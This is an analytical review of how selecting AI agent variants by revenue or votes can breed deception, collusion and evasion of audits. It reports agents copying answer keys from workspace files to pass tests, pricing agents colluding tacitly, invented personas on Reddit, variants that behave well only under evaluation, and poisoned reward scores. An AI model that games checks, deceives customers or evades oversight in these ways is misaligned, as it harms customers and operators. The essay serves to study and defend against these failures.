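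Strategies developed under deceptive advice transferred better to new scenarios. When agents took a strategy from one scenario to nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every contest after deceptive advice, while Qwen won 67 percent after honest advice. If each figure comes from nine contests, Qwen won nine after deceptive advice and six after honest advice, and two equally good strategies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Repeating the contests would add runs without adding scenarios. Promising whatever the client wants may well transfer more easily than an honest pitch that relies on a bidder's particular strengths, but the evidence for this is weak.

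### One prompt for two competitors

Sellers can also earn more at their customers' expense without making any false statement. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes a simulated market in which two agents running on GPT-5.2 sold competing products. Both agents set a price in each of 30 periods. Each could see its own costs, sales and profits, but only its competitor's prices. They couldn't message each other.

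Economists compare such prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge. Collusion keeps prices above the competitive level, and it is tacit when the sellers do this only by watching each other's prices.

Both agents used the same extra instructions, which started out empty. After the agents played in four markets, a language model read the full records and rewrote the instructions. Tian repeated this for three rounds, then tried the final instructions in four new markets.

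Prices were above the competitive level before any rewriting, so prompt optimisation didn't create the collusion, and it didn't significantly change total profit. But each seller's profit was closer to its share under a monopoly after the third rewrite than at the start (p = 0.0303). Prices also became steadier, and the pattern carried over to the new markets. With three rewrites and two measures, Tian could have made up to six comparisons with the starting point, and a simple correction for six would raise the p-value to about 0.18. The result is suggestive, and it is more about how evenly and reliably the sellers shared their profits than about how much customers paid.

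The rewritten instructions were to keep a steady discount relative to the competitor, raise prices when the competitor did, and avoid being the most expensive. These look like ordinary business advice, so an operator looking for signs of collusion could easily miss them.

Tian's process also differs from selection by one operator because the rewriting model revised the prompt to raise the competitors' total profit, and both competitors used the result. Suppose two sellers make $10 each at high prices and $6 each at low prices, and a seller that undercuts the other makes $13 while the other makes $3. Selection for total profit would favor a prompt that keeps both prices high, because the sellers then make $20 together. But an operator who tests variants of one seller against a competitor with fixed high prices would keep the undercutter, which makes $13 instead of $10.

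Selection by a single operator could still favour high prices if the test ran long enough for the competitor to respond. Once the competitor also cut its price, the undercutter would make $6. Competing firms might also end up with similar prompts if they bought the same pricing tool.

Changing only the wording of a pricing agent's prompt can change its prices substantially. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments with two prompts, neither of which told agents to collude. One emphasized long-run profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. None of these experiments measured false statements, so they are evidence about harm to customers, not about deception.

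### Invented identities on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without users' knowledge. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted comments written by language models under 1,061 posts.

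The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models got only the text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also got the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts and comments. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. In all three conditions, the program wrote 16 drafts, a language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online after a researcher reviewed it.

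| Condition | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on past winners | 9.0% |
| Human comments | 2.7% |

The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma from their comments. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7 percent. This is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions but nearly three times the human rate. The researchers' percentages cover only 478 posts because they exclude posts that were later deleted. Excluding them would raise the rates if posters who stay and argue are less likely to delete their posts and more likely to award deltas.

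Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These are clear cases of deception, since a language model has no such history and readers of a debate may give personal experience a lot of weight.

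The experiment can't show that the lies were persuasive, because it didn't vary identity. The three conditions differed in what the models had been given or trained on, and all of them concealed that a machine was writing. The comments may have won deltas because they were well argued, or because each was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers did allow for the accounts' reply speed, and the advantage over human comments remained.

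To measure the effect of a false identity, they would have had to post the same arguments with and without an invented biography, at random. If the biography raised the rate from 17 to 22 percent, the formula for comparing two variants gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.05² ≈ 980

posts for each version. The researchers had 478 in total.

In the generic and personalised conditions, the tournament was a form of selection with fixed weights, since it kept one draft in 16. But the judge was a language model, not the people awarding deltas, and winning drafts weren't used to generate later ones. If the judge preferred drafts with a moving personal story, the tournament would have made false identities more common. The researchers don't report in their abstract how many drafts contained a false identity, so readers can't tell from it whether this happened.

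According to the abstract, no forum user raised the suspicion that a machine had written the comments, so the accounts kept their deltas and karma throughout the experiment. Afterwards the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, and all the listed accounts were suspended. Reddit also made "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An operator selecting on karma during those four months would have seen the gains but not the later penalties.

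### The missing revenue experiment

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have selected among variants of a fixed model by revenue and also measured their honesty. Pilgrim and colleagues come closest in design, but they measured whether answers were correct rather than honest. *Moloch's Bargain* measured misrepresentation in sales pitches but trained the model's weights. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also trained the weights, and training a model only to persuade produced misaligned behaviour nobody had asked for.

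In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) prompted GPT-5-nano to act as either a general assistant or a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios and the assistant in two, while each clearly chose the right product in three. Some replies made offers that the product facts didn't support. No customer bought anything in the test, and five scenarios with one reply each are far too few to tell whether the sales prompt made such offers more common.

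An older experiment, *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did select on money. Buyer agents haggled with seller agents over 20 items, and all the models' weights stayed fixed. Before each turn, the buyer's prompt specified an emotion for it to feel, such as anger or sadness. The program kept the emotional patterns that saved the most money in the fewest turns, then recombined and altered them. Average savings rose from 11.4 percent of the asking price after one generation to 41.7 percent after five.

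Selection spread displays of emotion because they swayed the other party. A buyer agent that acts angry to get a discount is arguably misleading the seller, but its anger doesn't contradict any document, so it wouldn't count as deception on the measure used for sales pitches and bids.

Long and colleagues also report deception by the sellers, including false claims about an item's condition and about demand from other buyers. They attribute it to the optimisation, but the program evolved only the buyers' emotions. The sellers kept their ordinary prompts throughout, so their lies must have come from the underlying models or from the way they reacted to the buyers. The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often the sellers lied before and after the optimisation. Evolving the sellers on profit and checking each claim against the item's description would show whether selection increases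 deception, provided that a second line of sellers was copied at random for comparison.

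## Whether the operator's control makes this selection harmless

In nearly every loop described so far, an operator or the operator's software decides which variants to copy. In 2026, researchers argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) over how much safer this control makes selection. They were mostly concerned with AI that seizes resources or resists shutdown, which is far worse than flattery or spam, but several of their arguments also apply to an ordinary operator.

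### Hendrycks on competition

The dispute began with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among corporations and militaries will probably make agents with undesirable traits the most successful. His *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. "Selfish" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply conscious intent.

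DP Tribune reports an example from the 2023 paper in which two companies each ask an AI to plan a marketing campaign. One company tells its AI not to break the law, and the other tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. Hendrycks expects the second AI to generally do better because it has more options.

The two AIs could be the same model with one line of the prompt changed, so the example fits operator selection well. But extra options help only if some of them are profitable, and a seller who depends on repeat customers can earn more by being honest. Hendrycks makes a narrower claim about businesses in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, where he says that cheats will most likely win when cheating is "highly lucrative and difficult to detect".

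### Breeding and open ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario from an "ecosystem" scenario. In the first, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the second, selection arises from an open environment, where whatever survives and copies itself becomes common.

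Müller and colleagues expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because even very simple self-copying programs have done so. In Tierra, for example, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone judging them. Stuff reports that Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, although an AI could still escape that control.

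Operator selection belongs with breeding, since people choose the metric and control the copying. How close it comes to an ecosystem is harder to judge. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction without a way to measure it. They propose checking an agent system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
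- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting.
- Something selects among them, such as engagement or market performance.
- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers and similar tools.

An OpenClaw agent whose operator selects on revenue could easily have the last four properties on Rana and Singh's list. It would then lack only the ability to copy itself, so a lot depends on the operator's control over copying. Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much.

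### An agent that pays its own costs

An agent that pays for its own model calls and hosting falls between the two settings. Suppose each variant spends $5 a day on these expenses. An honest variant earns $4 a day from customers, and one that exaggerates earns $6. If both start with $30, after 30 days the honest variant has run out of money and the other has $60. The honest variant is eliminated without the operator comparing their honesty or deciding to drop either one.

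Pilgrim and colleagues modelled this situation in their arithmetic markets, where agents dropped out when they went bankrupt. They say the selection emerges from the market, but they also compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of success. Both descriptions are fair, because the market removed agents, but the researchers set the prices and their program made every copy.

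An operator's control over the selection of real agents depends largely on how the survivors are copied. An operator who reads an agent's conversations before cloning it is still fully a breeder. If a program automatically clones any agent that has $60, the operator still controls the copying, but customers' spending determines which agents qualify. If an agent can rent a server and start a copy with its own money, the operator has lost control of reproduction, and the setting is an ecosystem.

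### Boudry's case for domestication

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. The letter condenses his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which relies on several premises that can be judged separately.

His first premise is that selection makes creatures selfish only when it is blind. Boudry and Friederich had already made this point against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not breeding from them, while other breeders bred dogs to fight. The outcome depends on what the breeder selects for, so Hendrycks can't take his first step, from "AI evolves" to "AI becomes selfish", without showing that the selection is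 blind.

The second premise is that people still control which AIs reproduce. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as a move toward an ecosystem. Boudry answers that the system's designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. An operator who chooses revenue as the metric has the same kind of control.

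Müller and colleagues object that control is already spread among many parties. Anyone can copy an open model or an agent template, and platforms may select for engagement, virality or evasion of filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry's third premise is that selection by many breeders is not blind selection. Thousands of people bred crops and dogs in medieval times without a central plan, and he argues that breeders' differing tastes make it less likely that one selfish type of AI takes over.

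That argument depends on operators wanting different things. A shoe shop and a travel agency may want very different agents, but if both select agents by revenue and the same exaggerations bring in sales, their agents will come to exaggerate in the same ways.

Boudry also accepts that selection for engagement may cause social harm. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and his fourth premise is that such harm comes from people's pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. This is a reasonable answer to fears of an AI takeover, but in giving it he concedes most of what matters about flattery and spam. The comparison also doesn't fit an operator who wanted honest agents well, because tobacco companies in his example intend the addiction, whereas this operator may not know that the agents have begun to lie.

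The last premise is about intelligence. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not weaken human control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it provides little evidence about an agent with an email account and a budget.

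Boudry and Friederich have a better historical argument that competition need not erode safety. Aviation became much safer in a competitive market, and they attribute such progress to regulation, liability and customers' demand for safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Those pressures depend on people finding out about failures, which they do after a plane crash but may not after a false claim about organic cotton.

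### The rejoinder

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by what it does, because they can't predict its behaviour from its internal structure. Behavioural tests easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

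Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowledge of genetics. That is true but not very reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that domesticated potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Müller and colleagues also argue that deception would give AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to copy itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. The experiments therefore show that an operator's control over copying can fail, but not that selection among prompts would make it fail.

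Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense. In biology, a deceiver gains at the expense of the deceived, and deception spreads because it helps the deceiver's genes spread. He argues that a deployed model has no such stake in deception, since its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

The number of copies of a base model may not depend on whether it deceives, but it does for a variant in a revenue test if a false claim wins sales and the operator copies the best seller. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that a properly Darwinian case would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both heritable and advantageous. An operator could create these conditions while controlling every copy.

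He adds that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models. Retraining might make an operator's agents more honest too, but it wouldn't remove a misleading sales pitch from their prompts.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry considers it plausible that AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. Müller and colleagues think the possibility of catastrophe justifies regulation before the evidence is complete. Boudry replies that excessive precaution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power.

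### Harm without selfishness

Selfishness may be the wrong thing to argue about. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao take this position in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues cite the article among warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, wrong answers in their token market resemble the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, but no agent there was pursuing its own interest. So even if Boudry is right that domesticated AI won't seek power, it could still harm its customers by giving them bad advice.

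### An honest operator who sees only revenue

An operator may want honest sales agents but compare them only by their first week of revenue. If the operator read the conversations, they would reject any agent that invents product features. Control over which agents are copied serves the operator's intention, the revenue metric and this informed judgment very differently.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder deliberately pursues a trait, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the change. This operator selects methodically for revenue and may also be selecting unconsciously for dishonesty. Boudry and Friederich treat unconscious selection as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", though their example is a military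 that deliberately breeds lethal AI.

An honest operator won't write a prompt that tells an agent to lie, and may choose a base model that rarely lies. But once a rewriting model has produced a misleading variant, the operator's good intentions have no further effect unless the operator acts on them. In the earlier sales example, copying agents in proportion to their first-week sales multiplies the odds of the deceptive variant by 1.5 each round, whatever the operator intended.

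Inspection can reverse this. Suppose the operator reads some conversations before each round of copying, and so removes a share v of the deceptive agents but none of the honest ones. The odds of the deceptive variant then multiply each round by

1.5 × (1 − v)

which is below 1 if v is more than one-third. So the operator doesn't need to catch every liar, only enough of them to cancel their advantage in sales.

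But some lies are easier to catch than others. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release for *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for traits that help AI escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The same logic applies to inspection. Suppose two deceptive variants sell equally well, and the operator catches half of the agents that tell crude lies but only a tenth of those that mislead subtly. Relative to the honest variant, they change each round by factors of

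crude: 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

subtle: 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35

If the subtle and crude variants start in equal numbers, the subtle one outnumbers the crude one by about 19 to 1 after five rounds, and it also gains on the honest variant. Neither variant needs any information about the inspection for this to happen. It happens only if a person or a rewriting model has already produced the subtle variant, and if its lies sell as well as the crude variant's.

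Control over copying is most useful once the operator discovers that a variant has lied. The operator can then switch off that variant and all its descendants, which might not be possible in an ecosystem where agents copy themselves. But if the operator has published the variant's prompt or shared it on a service like EvoMap, other people may keep using it.

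## Checks on harmful selection and how they fail

An operator who wants honest agents but compares them by revenue needs a check that can reject an agent despite its higher revenue. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from the production system for reviewing contracts and code that Wahi ran for several months in 2026. Wahi's other paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares more defences but tests none of them on a language model.

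| Check | What it acts on | Wahi's production system |
|---|---|---|
| Second metric with a veto | Choice of winner | Not used; panels of judges only proposed |
| Hidden test cases | Memorised answers | Used |
| Canary cases | Leaked answers | Used |
| Fixed rules | Text of a change | Used |
| Reading the changes | Text of a change | Used, with a language model as reader |
| Rollback | Prompts already adopted | Used when the pass rate fell |

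### A second metric that can veto the winner

Operators usually pick the winner of an A/B test by one metric, but they can reject it if it does badly on a few others, called guardrail metrics. Hamming's *Voice Agent A/B Testing Guide* recommends this and warns that a variant can score better on the main metric while giving users a worse experience. Hamming is a vendor, and its advice is not based on an experiment.

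For a sales agent, complaints are an obvious guardrail, but they are rare. Suppose an honest variant sells to 10 percent of visitors and a deceptive one to 15 percent, and that 1 percent of the first agent's buyers complain and 2 percent of the second's. By the usual formula, the operator needs about 680 visitors per variant to detect the difference in sales. Detecting the difference in complaints takes

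n ≈ 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

buyers per variant, or between 15,000 and 23,000 visitors. When the sales result is clear, the operator will have about one complaint against the honest variant and two against the deceptive one. A guardrail that vetoes only a statistically significant rise in complaints will therefore almost never stop the deceptive variant. It would work better if the operator kept the old variant until the new one had shown that its complaints were no higher than some fixed limit, but few small operators have enough customers for that.

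The second metric also has to measure something different from the first. Customer satisfaction would be a poor guardrail against flattery because people like being agreed with. Wahi makes a similar point about panels of judge models, whose members may all prefer long answers or familiar phrases.

### Test cases hidden from the rewriting model

A prompt can score well because the model that rewrites it has copied in answers from the test cases. To detect this, Wahi split each large enough set of cases once, at the start, and hid one part from the models that diagnosed failures and wrote changes. The program reported only the overall pass rate on the hidden cases.

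The best evidence that prompts improved beyond the visible cases comes from a set of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gain on the hidden cases was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could change a result by one. In the smaller sets, only four to eight cases were hidden, and Wahi treats those results as a possible warning rather than a measurement.

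Hidden cases also become less reliable if the operator uses them to choose winners. Suppose twenty equally good variants each have a 70 percent chance of passing any case, and the operator tests them all on the same 50 hidden cases. The best will score about 82 percent by luck alone. Wahi therefore recommends a final set of cases that nobody has used for any decision.

Errors in the answer key are harder to guard against. In the production system, a faulty import marked some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake, and the rewriting model deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a test on hidden cases with the same faulty labels, the deletion would still have looked like an improvement.

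### Cases that no honest agent can pass

A canary case is a test case whose answer key is deliberately wrong, so an agent that gives the keyed answer has probably seen the key. Wahi got the idea from a mistake in a set of 47 contract reviews. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, and agents began passing it.

The agents had found files of earlier results in their workspace and copied the expected answers, scoring 100 percent on the set. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agents' access to the file system, the score fell to 68.1 percent. Across six sets, scores ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent without the answers, compared with 100 percent on every set when the answers were available.

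Wahi then planted such cases, called canaries. They can reveal a leak even if the operator doesn't know how the answers got out, but an agent that copied most answers and not the canary's would go undetected. Wahi adds that an ambiguous case or a faulty scoring program could cause a false alarm. Because a higher score on canaries indicates a worse agent, Wahi also says they should not count toward the main score.

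Canaries do little against flattery or deception. A sales agent can lie to customers without an answer key, so a lying agent fails the canary just as an honest one does.

### Fixed rules

In Wahi's system, a program checked every proposed change before it took effect. It rejected any change that added more than one example, made more than two edits to the instructions (five for a major restructuring), told the agent to read files or run commands, or broke the required output format. The language model that reviewed each change could not overrule a rejection. The program also undid any change that lowered the pass rate on the visible cases.

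Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty rounds:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two contained too many examples.
- One replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder.
- One passed a canary case.

Not all of these rejections stopped a harmful change. The two prompts with too many examples were rejected because the rewriting model's instructions allowed three examples and the program allowed one. The placeholder case is doubtful too. Without a scoring guide, the judge wrote replies that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program entered 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The tally lists this rejection under the automatic checks, but elsewhere Wahi says that the system promoted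 the prompt and only a human audit caught it.

A rule can catch only the problems its author anticipated. Wahi points out that a limit of two edits per round doesn't limit the total, so the edits can still replace a whole prompt over time. The pass-rate test has a more basic weakness, because it accepts any prompt that doesn't lower the score, including one that scores well by using vocabulary the judge rates highly.

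A program could compare the prices and materials a sales agent states with the catalogue. That would stop some of the lies that matter most, but a program can't easily check a claim that other buyers loved the product.

### Reading what changed

Prompts are easier to inspect than weights because anyone can read the added and deleted lines, but predicting the effects of those lines is harder. The language model that reviewed changes for Wahi approved all six changes that later lowered the pass rate, including one that lowered it from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

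The position of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. In one set, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open files it didn't have. Adding an instruction to stop trying fixed two. Wahi then placed nearly the same instruction above the original order to read a file and stated that the new instruction took priority, and all four cases passed. A reader who saw only the added sentence could not have predicted that result.

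The same sentence can also be sound policy or a memorised answer, and the reader has to know where it came from to tell which. A limit on the length of contracts is a good rule if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the rewriting model added it because three failed cases exceeded that number.

Human approval worked better than automatic scanning in a test by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They tried to plant 40 kinds of harmful content in two agent programs. Hermes kept all 40 when it turned its own experience into new skills, because it doesn't scan those skills by default. One attack failed when skills were installed the ordinary way, which includes a scan. OpenClaw held all 40 until its user approved them.

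Lin and colleagues count those 40 as blocked, but they didn't measure how many a busy user would approve. They also write in their conclusion that the scanner blocked 5 of 8 attacks, which doesn't match the 1 in 40 in their results. OpenClaw's approval step may not cover everything that changes an agent, since Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version saved misinformation to memory during routine background runs.

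### Rollback

If a bad variant gets through, the operator can restore an older one. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends restoring a version the team has marked as known to be good, which may not be the most recent one. It also recommends giving a new version 5 to 10 percent of traffic at first, automating rollback so that it takes less than five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. The guidance is sensible, but AWS offers no data on how often it prevents harm.

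Slow change is the hardest to catch this way. Lin and colleagues calculate that an agent that loses 1 percent of its compliance with safety rules in each generation loses about 40 percent over fifty generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. They assume the 1 percent and haven't measured it in any agent. At that rate, an alarm that sounds when a version is 5 percent worse than the one before it would never go off, while one that compares each version with the original would go off in the sixth generation.

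Rollback restores a prompt, not the customers' money, and it may not clear an agent's memory.

### When an audit becomes a selection criterion

An audit also selects for the lies it tends to miss, as in the earlier example of crude and subtle deception, and the number of catches can hide this. Suppose one kind of variant misstates prices and another misquotes customer reviews. Only 10 percent of the first kind pass each audit, because prices are easy to check, but 60 percent of the second kind pass. If an operator starts with 1,000 of each and adds no new ones, three audits leave

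prices: 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1

reviews: 1,000 × 0.6³ = 216

Three audits have cut the number of deceptive variants from 2,000 to 217, but nearly all the rest are of the kind that the audit is bad at finding. The first audit caught 65 percent of the deceptive variants it examined, and a fourth would catch only 40 percent. An operator who sees catches fall from 1,300 to 330 to about 150 might conclude that the problem is almost solved.

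An operator who tells the rewriting model why earlier variants failed the audit will sooner get variants that pass without being better. Wahi's system gave the model these reasons and allowed up to three attempts per change. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be better suited to that reviewer. Withholding the reasons would slow this down, but it would also slow real improvements. Auditors can also change their methods so that passing one audit gives a variant no special advantage in the next.

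Eicher (2026) tested audits that change over time in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using a simulation without language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it does. A deceptive belief looks good on the test but does harm. Models that score well on the test leave more copies.

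If the two numbers are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raised that share to 34.7 percent on average. If the two numbers matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs could exist.

Eicher then compared several remedies with a fixed test. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself and lowered the models' true value. Making the test gradually more accurate cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both with random changes to the beliefs cut the share by 8.7 points and raised true value. The paper's conclusion also claims a significant gain in test scores for this combination, but its results show no detectable difference (p = 0.554).

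Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear which part of the combination was responsible for the result. The simulation also assumes that the test becomes more accurate, which would be expected to let fewer deceptive beliefs through. It shows that changing the questions may not be enough, but its percentages can't be applied to real agents.

Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that a variant that behaves well only during evaluation will beat both an honest variant, whose safe behavior puts it at a disadvantage, and an openly unsafe one, which evaluators remove. They call this deceptive evolution. They didn't test it in their 40 attacks, and the supporting experiment they cite involved training a model's weights. For prompts on a fixed model, it remains a plausible prediction, and it requires someone or something to write a variant that can distinguish an audit from work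 for a customer.

### False rewards and bought votes

All these checks depend on genuine scores. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the scores aren't genuine. GPT-4.1 answered requests and rewrote its own system prompt 50 times to improve its scores, while its weights stayed fixed. All the requests in the main experiments were harmful. The researchers then measured how often the agent complied with a separate set of harmful requests.

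| Scores given to the rewriting model | Compliance at the start | Highest during rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Helpfulness, with false scores planted in the requests | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with each request clearly marked off | 7% | 15% |

The second row involves no false scores. The helpfulness score probably gave some credit for safe answers, while the correctness score did not, so an operator's ordinary choice of metric made a large difference. The fourth row is the most worrying for operators who learn from customer conversations, because the attacker needed no access to the scoring system. Even when only a tenth of the requests were harmful and falsely scored, compliance reached 18 percent.

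The experiment reported the worst of 50 rewrites, so every setup may look somewhat more dangerous than its final prompt was. It also tested rewriting with a target rather than selection among variants. Selection should still be vulnerable to the same false scores, since the operator would copy whichever variant scored best. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent metrics and investigating when they disagree, but didn't test this.

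Bought or automated votes corrupt the metric more directly, and a few can be enough. Suppose two variants each reach 1,000 readers, and the first gets 55 upvotes and the second 50. Six false votes for the second reverse the order, and 27 make its lead statistically significant. This can happen even if nobody is attacking the operator. A variant that trades votes with other agents, as in the "Karma for Karma" campaign on Moltbook, will win a karma test for that reason alone, and the operator will copy the vote-trading along with the rest of its prompt.

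### What platforms and model providers can change

A platform can change what it counts. If only the first five posts of the day counted toward karma, the high-volume agent in the earlier example would fall from 50 points a day to 2.5, while the agent that posted five times would keep its 20. Unlike a cap on posting, this rule lets an agent keep posting, but the extra posts earn no karma. An operator could still earn 50 points a day by spreading the posts across twenty accounts, so the rule also needs some limit on easily created accounts.

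Counting votes only from verified accounts would make false votes harder to cast. But only about 7 percent of agents on Moltbook were listed as human-verified in June, so the rule would probably discard many genuine votes too. Limits on posting have also shown weaknesses on Moltbook, where newcomers hadn't been posting heavily and payment came from an outside website.

Labels for automated accounts address only the lie that the account is a person's. They would have prevented the Reddit experiment's accounts from passing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim, but they wouldn't correct a false claim about a battery. Selection could also remove a voluntary label, because an operator who tests variants with and without it will drop it if readers upvote labelled accounts less.

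Model providers can suspend an operator's account for breaking their usage policies, which stops all the variants running on it at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud and spam. But a provider sees requests to its model, not the shop's catalogue, so it often can't tell whether a product claim is false. An operator can also move to another provider or download an open model. Enforcement is a form of audit, so it will favour variants whose wording doesn't attract attention.

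### Legal duties in late 2026

The relevant laws apply to what an agent does, whether a person wrote its prompt or selection produced it. They differ in how much intent they require on the operator's part.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts in commerce, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that a business meant to deceive. An operator whose sales agent invents product features can therefore be liable even if a rewriting model introduced the claim and nobody read it. California's narrower bot law, Section 17941 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while intending to mislead people about its artificial identity. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable under that law.

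Since October 2024, a federal rule (16 CFR 465.8) has prohibited buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or likes generated by bots. The ban applies if the buyer knew or should have known the indicators were fake and uses them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. It would cover an operator who bought such followers on an ordinary social network to promote a product. Karma on Moltbook is a harder case, because votes there are supposed to come from bots and few readers would mistake them for human approval.

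The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's decisions. But the practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so exaggerating the quality of a $20 lamp would be unlikely to qualify.

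Two disclosure duties in Article 50 of the same Act have applied since August 2026, but neither covers flattery. The first requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An operator who builds an agent on a rented model and offers it under their own name may well count as the agent's provider. Under the second, those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

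For selection, a fine is another cost of discovery, and it is likely to arrive even later than refunds do.
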